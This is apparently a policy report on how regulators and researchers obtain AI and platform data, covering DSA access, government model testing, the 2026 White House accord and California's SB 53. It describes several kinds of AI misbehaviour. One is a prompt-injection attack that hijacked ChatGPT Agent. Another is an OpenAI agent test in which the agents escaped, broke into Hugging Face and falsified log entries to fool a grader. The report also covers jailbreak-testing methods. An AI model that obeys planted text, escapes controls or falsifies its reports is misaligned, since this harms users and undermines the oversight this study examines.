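Researchers must make their results public free of charge, so regulators can read them. The Commission can then demand data itself. The text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* also lets it require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. But a worrying study does not oblige the Commission to open a case.

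### An application to study TikTok

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their attempt to use the law to get data from TikTok. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on the platform had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply, and for internal records such as the content users had reported.

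A research team applied for TikTok data through the Dutch authority on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. The Dutch authority could give only a non-binding opinion, because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused the application on 19 February 2026. The team had met two of the seven conditions listed in the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

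| Condition | Result for the TikTok application |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | Not proved |
| Is independent of commercial interests | Not explained in enough detail |
| Has disclosed who funds the research | Met |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Not proved |
| Needs these data, for this period | Not justified |
| Studies systemic risk in the EU or measures against it | Met |
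| Will publish the results free of charge | Did not explain what it could publish without exposing personal data |

Although the team worked full time at universities, they failed the first requirement because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for preparing the application like a bid for research funding, when it was a legal request that a platform could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which will be easier for large universities than for small ones.

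If the Irish regulator had approved the application, TikTok would have received the formal request and had 15 days to object. The team would then have agreed terms of access with TikTok and analysed the data, probably on a secure system. The regulator could have ended the team's access if the team stopped meeting the conditions.

### The first year

EU lawmakers intended the right to platforms' internal data to start on 17 February 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, applied that day for data about chatbots ahead of the European Parliament elections in June. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the right took effect 20 months later, after the elections.

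The national coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that the coordinators had not yet approved any applications, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). One article from the same month says that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google, but AlgorithmWatch itself mentions only a request.

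Some of the delay occurs because coordinators examine applications closely and go back to the researchers several times. A team that wants to compare platforms must apply separately for each one. Researchers also have to guess what internal data exist, much as the EPA could not know which studies DuPont held. The DSA tries to solve this by requiring platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns's notes describe the catalogues as superficial so far.

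The Commission has been firmer about public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. It had already accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made such data too hard to get.

Nobody had internal data under Article 40 by September, so no study based on it could have informed a regulator's decision by then. Research from outside the companies may have informed one. In late 2023, the nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about elections in Germany and Switzerland and found factual errors in about a third of its answers. In May 2024, the Commission formally demanded documents from Microsoft about the risks of Bing's AI features, including false answers that could mislead voters, though the timing does not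 prove that the study prompted the demand.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission put ChatGPT on its list on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot there, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records no further additions by mid-October. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Google Search and Bing were already on the list, so researchers can also apply for data about the AI answers in their results.

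The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. But many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear whether Article 40 covers those conversations. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

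ChatGPT conversations are private, so researchers will get little from the right to public data. If the right to internal data covers only web searches, researchers could study which news sites ChatGPT cites but perhaps not how it responds to a depressed teenager. Even if read broadly, the right would probably not cover models that a company tests but has not released, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

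### Three routes to chatbot conversations

Strauss and colleagues found that universities, like companies, publish little about the harms of AI products in use. One likely reason is that academics lack usage data. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, proposes three ways to give them this data.

Users can donate their own conversations by downloading their history and sending it to a researcher, or by installing a browser extension that copies what they see. Nicholas thinks this raises few privacy concerns because each donor consents. However, donors may share more than they intended, and their conversations can include details about relatives or colleagues who did not consent. Donors are also unlikely to be typical users. In one project, WildChat, researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who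 agreed to share their conversations. According to Nicholas, when those users tried a publicly known prompt for getting around the model's restrictions, it worked 70 per cent of the time. However, people who want a free and openly recorded chatbot may differ from other users.

Companies can also block data donations. In 2021 Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which replied that the agreement did not require the shutdown.

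The second route is a transparency report, in which a company publishes totals, such as how many people ask for medical advice. Totals carry little privacy risk unless a group is so small that readers could work out who is in it. But the company chooses what to count and can turn the report into marketing. Nicholas suggests letting outside experts set some of the questions. For example, if a patient fell ill after following a chatbot's advice, health officials could ask how often people use the chatbot to diagnose that illness.

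In the third route, the company shares conversations directly with researchers. This provides the most complete data but poses the greatest privacy risk, because people confide in chatbots and most would not know that a stranger was reading. It also poses a commercial risk, because the conversations could be used to train a competing model. Nicholas describes how researchers trained one for about $300 using 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

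A company can reduce the privacy risk with a "clean room", a monitored system where researchers can run calculations but cannot see or remove individual records. It can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Differential privacy works better for studying common harms than rare, catastrophic ones. Noise that typically shifts a count by about ten makes no practical difference to a count of 40,000 medical questions, but it makes a count of three people seeking help with a biological weapon meaningless.

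### Companies that analyse their own logs

When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, AI companies published almost nothing about how people used their products. They have since found ways to study conversations without staff reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system. The company's Claude model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users. Claude describes each remaining group and checks the description for private information before analysts see it.

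The team ran Clio on a million conversations and found that building websites and apps was the most common use. They also tested it on thousands of invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and Clio recovered the right topics 94 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) likewise used AI to classify messages that no researcher read. It found that by mid-2025 nearly three quarters of messages were unrelated to work.

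Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's analyses of ChatGPT conversations because they don't have the conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the software that flags such conversations wrongly flagged just one in 1,000 of the other users, about 1,000 of those 1,500 would be false alarms. If it missed many real cases, the true figure could be higher. OpenAI warned that small changes in method can make a large difference when measuring such rare events, but readers cannot tell how large the error is or whether the figure is too high or too low.

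A regulator could measure the software's errors without reading anyone's conversations. It could give the company several thousand invented conversations, some with signs of suicidal intent, and see which ones the software flags. The regulator would also need to know that the company had searched all the relevant logs, and an auditor would have to inspect the company's systems to confirm this. Finally, it would need to know that the company had not run five analyses and published the most flattering one. Registering each analysis in advance, as drug companies do with trials, would help with this.

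### Safe harbours for outside testers

Researchers can also learn about a chatbot by testing it themselves, as the Bing study did. This requires no private data, but testing whether safeguards work means trying to bypass them, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. Companies can respond by closing the tester's account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films.

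In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To stop a company from favouring friendly researchers, a university or nonprofit could decide who qualifies, or the company could offer a fair appeal against suspension.

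One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals would pose as them. Longpre and colleagues would protect people only if they followed the disclosure rules and avoided harm, so somebody who used a model to commit fraud would get no protection. This answers the objection better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company cannot easily tell a researcher asking about nerve agents from a poisoner until afterwards. Companies therefore have good reason to want to approve research on the most dangerous subjects in advance.

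A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer hacking, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for such AI research. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came largely from the companies' terms of service and not from copyright law, which makes the companies' promises more important.

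Developers have mostly made narrower promises. OpenAI has protected good-faith security researchers since it started paying for reports of software flaws in 2023, but that programme did not cover ways to get around a model's restrictions. Google's 2025 programme for AI flaws also excluded them. In 2024, Anthropic began paying invited testers for reporting them. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any developer can adopt.

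Programmes that pay people to test AI models do not necessarily provide regulators with evidence. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first approved tester who could get its model to answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt. Testers had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so a tester who succeeded could not freely show the result to a government.

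## Voluntary sharing of AI safety data with governments

Government testers in Britain and the United States see more of a developer's unreleased work than almost any academic or paid tester. They have no legal right to this access, which developers grant under agreements that a company can abandon. In 2026 the US government was as unreliable a partner as any company. It kept its testing rules secret, stopped publishing its testers' reports and, for a time, asked American developers not to show new models to Britain.

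### Two institutes, five names

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department.

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same time, inside the standards agency NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. The center got its latest name, CAISSI, after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

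At the 2023 summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but they were slow to do it. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to early access. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements promising the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Both companies kept working with it after the change of president.

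### What the testers receive

Anthropic's September 2025 post, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, describes the arrangement, in which the company provided much more than login access.

| What the developer provides | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Models and safeguards before release | What a new system can do while the company can still change it |
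| A version with the safeguards off | How much the model could help someone who got past them |
| Documents on how the safeguards work and which flaws the company already knows | Where to look for new flaws |
| The scores that filters give each conversation | How close a failed attack came to working |

The last item saves testers a lot of time because it lets them see when a blocked attack scored just above the cut-off, so they can try small variations in wording. Otherwise, they would know only that the filter blocked the attack.

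Repeated access also lets an institute measure change. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute said it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general way around the safeguards on biological help rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, a comparison neither developer could have made alone.

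The access does not include customers' usage logs or staff messages, so it is much less useful after an accident.

### A flaw in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested it. OpenAI described the testing that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*.

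CAISI used early access to learn how OpenAI's agent worked, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI's testers got past those protections by also hijacking the AI, which means planting text that the agent reads and obeys as if its user had written it. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

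The British institute worked on the product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering changes.

The test clearly made the product safer, and it needed people who understood both ordinary hacking and AI. Cooperation was also easy in this case because OpenAI wanted to know about a flaw that let criminals into its customers' accounts, and the repair took a day. A finding that delayed a launch by two months would test the relationship more, but neither company's post describes such a finding.

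### The June order

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government their most capable hacking models up to 30 days before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Thirty days is a big improvement on the week or less that the British institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is long enough to run benchmarks and attack the safeguards, but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices.

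The administration wrote the details into a separate framework. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised the document in August but had not released it by 10 September, and later refused public-records requests for it.

Testing can go ahead while the framework is secret, because officials can show it to the companies that need to follow it. But outsiders can't judge the testing, because they can't tell which models the framework covers, whether every developer gets the same treatment, or what officials do with a bad result. There is some case for hiding the tests themselves, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, but that would justify redacting only a few passages.

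The export controls on Anthropic's models, which followed within days of the order, made the scheme look less voluntary than it sounded.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino describes four layers of checks. If an agent under test finds a way onto the internet, the first layer, the company's own controls, should detect it. An internal team makes sure the detection works and somebody repairs the gap. An external auditor then assesses whether the controls do their job. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they found. The example is realistic, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under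 test had reached systems they should not have.

The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models. But the document he signed that day required outside auditors, and CAISSI had been examining the models for two years.

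People's opinions of the accord mostly matched their opinions of regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left questions open. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

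None of the four layers involves telling the government about an accident. The White House's AI task force demanded incident reports ten days later, after Anthropic's accidental visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Within two weeks, the administration had praised self-policing and issued what sounded like an order.

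### Britain loses access, then regains it

Sometime before October, the administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release. The request became widely known only when officials dropped it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the reversal, which the *Telegraph* had reported on 11 October. Reuters got no immediate comment from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the reasons for the request and its reversal remain unclear.

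The episode exposed a weakness in voluntary sharing. Even a developer willing to let Britain test its model could decide against it to avoid annoying its own government. If a British law had entitled the institute to test any frontier model sold in Britain, the developer would at least have had a legal reason to turn down its government's request.

The United States also stands to lose when the British institute can't test an American model, because much of the world's public testing capacity then goes unused. The US institute, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

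### Who CAISSI answers to

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said the department's own secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

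The Associated Press followed on 8 November with an account based on two unnamed former officials, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The officials said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

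Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both are plausible, and the added support would matter for a body this small. But the missing reports make the risk of interference much more worrying. If CAISSI published its results, outsiders could spot a softened conclusion by comparing the results with the developer's system card and the British institute's findings. Without publication, they could not tell whether officials had suppressed a test's findings or the test had found nothing.

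CAISSI did publish its draft guidance on measuring uplift that same month, but guidance of that kind does not name companies.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" for its board committee to meet to review compliance.

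The auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor has 31 days before the board committee is due to meet. Brundage and colleagues found that even a basic audit takes between a few weeks and a few months, so some committees will probably review compliance before they have an audit. The schedule is still much faster than legislation, since the audit requirement in Illinois, the first in any state law, does not begin until 2028.

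The companies do not appear to have promised to share any of the auditors' findings with the government. In Mascellino's account of the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* sets dates for hiring auditors and holding meetings but mentions no report to officials. The task force will therefore learn whether each company has an auditor, but it may not learn what the auditor concludes. According to the Associated Press, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

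The accord thus resembles the nuclear industry's INPO inspections without the regulator that can read the reports and shut a plant.

Officials could fix this without a new law by asking each company to let its auditor send the full report to CAISSI. A company might refuse, but officials would learn something from the refusal. Companies could fairly ask whether CAISSI would keep the report from other parts of government that buy AI or restrict its export.

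### The Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped to fund the biology trial, signed an agreement to exchange safety information. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) or corrupted training data.
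- Threats are attempts to steal or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

The categories fit cases where developers face a common threat. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on the others, and warning them does the sender little harm. The categories fit a company's own mistakes less well. OpenAI could have used the third category to tell other members that its agents had learned to break out of a test, but none of the three obviously covers the fact that staff had seen warnings and restarted the tests.

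The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 states that members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their models' safety. The Forum also drew on the agreement to develop guidance on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The update does not report how many warnings were sent, how many members sent one, or how quickly anybody acted. Outsiders therefore have no way to know whether one company is supplying nearly everything, as happened in the government's cyber-threat programme.

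Governments receive no information under the agreement. The Forum's founding mandate includes sharing with them, but in the update the Forum says only that it aims to build a channel to governments "as needed". Its planned next step was to include other frontier developers.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now communicate with the accord's signatories through the Forum instead of dealing with each company separately. The Reuters account of the same meeting does not mention this, so it needs confirmation. The arrangement would also be awkward, because neither Nvidia nor SpaceX belonged to the Forum at the time of the agreement. A single channel would save officials time and could produce figures comparable across companies. But the Forum works for its members, and a regulator that relied on it alone would receive only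 what all of them were willing to send.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

The accord is at least the third major set of promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first in July 2023 (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*), and nine more companies joined over the following year. Those promises, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), cover internal and external testing, security and public reporting, among other things. The companies also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. The promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

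*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to assess 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

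Those figures measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but said little about it, to avoid helping thieves, would score zero. Anything it told CAISI in confidence would not count either. The study therefore establishes that the public could confirm only about half of the companies' promises, not that companies broke the rest. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

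Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would keep risks below that level. They also agreed to be appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments. Companies should still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each company.

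*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues working with the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks did not quantify how much risk the company would accept or specify what result would make it pause development.

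The standard is demanding, and because the grades apply to documents, a careful company with a short framework would score badly. The most useful figure here is the 52 per cent, which suggests that the companies could improve considerably by copying one another, and that no company had written down some of what older industries consider basic.

The timing of disclosure also matters. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the March version experimental, replied that it was honouring them. Nobody could settle the dispute because there was no agreed definition of a release.

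### What voluntary sharing does well, and where it fails

The main advantage of voluntary sharing is speed. CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent led to a fix within a day, while European researchers waited nearly a year under the EU's new rules without receiving any internal data from a platform.

The companies also explain their systems to testers. A legal order can get a tester documents, but being on good terms with the engineers also lets the tester ask questions, such as why a filter scored one prompt higher than another. Companies can easily become less candid once their disclosures appear in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's did.

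Voluntary sharing can also give companies access to government expertise. In 2025 Anthropic described building a filter for questions about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish a dangerous question from a student's, without revealing secrets. In a test on invented prompts, the filter caught nearly 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic could not have written the list itself, and a rule requiring it to block dangerous nuclear questions would not have specified which questions were dangerous.

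However, voluntary sharing lets a company choose what to offer. Most of the arrangements focus on models that are about to be released, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an internal prototype, and the trouble started months before anyone proposed to release it. The accord improves on this by extending its controls to training, but the results stay inside the company.

Access is also easy to withdraw, though I know of no case in which a leading developer publicly ended its agreement with either institute. The clearest interruption came from the US government, which asked companies not to give the British institute access.

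Politics does the most damage to voluntary sharing because it affects what happens to good evidence after a company has shared it. A developer can give CAISI a model, its documents and a month to test it, and the public may still learn nothing. A law could keep sharing voluntary while protecting the testers' budget, requiring them to publish a summary of each test and limiting what other officials may do with the results. That would give a cautious company more reason to take part, but a company that didn't want to share could still refuse.

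## Reporting duties in US state law and the EU AI Act

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer decides what to share with the government. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make some of this disclosure mandatory. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents and test models. The Commission first used its power to demand information in August 2026.

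### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

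The table lists the main duties of the larger companies, taken from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| What the company provides | Who sees it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed every year; changes published within 30 days |
| A report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
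| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| A report of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| A warning of imminent death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

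The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside evaluators. The report on a new model must summarise the results of the company's risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. A company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. After an accident, an investigator can ask for the full version.

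A summary can satisfy the law even if the study behind it was weak. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". In the invented trial with 40 novices, the company could report that it found no statistically significant difference and leave out that twice as many people succeeded with the model as without it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The company would argue that a standard statistical phrase qualifies for this exemption.

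The confidential documents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, through a secure portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The quarterly summaries could be the most valuable, because companies run their most capable models internally before selling them. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI was not yet required to publish a report on it.

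Under SB 53, a company has to summarise only the internal-use assessments it makes. State officials may also have trouble sharing these summaries. The law lets them forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it gives no such permission for the summaries, which only staff with a specific need may read. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises restrictions of this kind because these assessments are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security.

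The public cannot get the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through a records request, and even lawmakers may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Because there are so few frontier developers, any useful detail may reveal which company is involved. The first report on incidents may be very short, because few events qualify.

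SB 53 lets a company follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if California's Office of Emergency Services finds the federal standard substantially equivalent or stricter. That standard would not have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them if the federal government adopted it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, according to O’Melveny, a law firm.

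### Why the break-in did not count

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state Assembly hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
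| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

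Only the last kind can occur without harm. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and found it uncertain whether each was met. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The incident happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena thought that greater catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured.

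Later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. METR found that agents had falsified log entries, though apparently to fool the automatic grader, and that hundreds of agents had attacked a real company. SB 53 names unsupervised cyberattacks as one source of catastrophic risk. METR and OpenAI published their reports 16 days after Snow spoke. Unless OpenAI had briefed the state privately, Snow's office decided that the incident did not qualify before it had the facts needed to apply the fourth category.

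Arnold and Llerena see a basic flaw in SB 53. A report is supposed to help officials work out whether an incident shows a new danger, but the law makes the company decide this before it has to report anything.

A report in July would have added little, because the form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI told the public more than that the day after it learned the agents were its own. A report on the warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May would have been much more useful. If SB 53 had covered a loss of control that injured nobody, the 15-day deadline would have fallen around mid-June, about a month before the attack. State officials could then have asked questions while the tests were still running.

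According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers raised the threshold to satisfy opponents, by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is sensible, because the state would gain little from a report on every stolen password. But lawmakers could easily write a rule that leaves those out and still covers agents escaping a test.

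State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked for a stronger law in August, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Nobody outside the state government can easily tell how well the existing duties work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

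### California's proposed changes

Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026 and released its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now write for themselves. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor.

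The recommendations also call for more incident reporting, but Newsom's office did not specify in its announcement which incidents would be added. Which incidents are covered matters more than the deadline or the size of the fine. A rule that covered every loss of control, including those that hurt nobody, would have applied to the events of May.

None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

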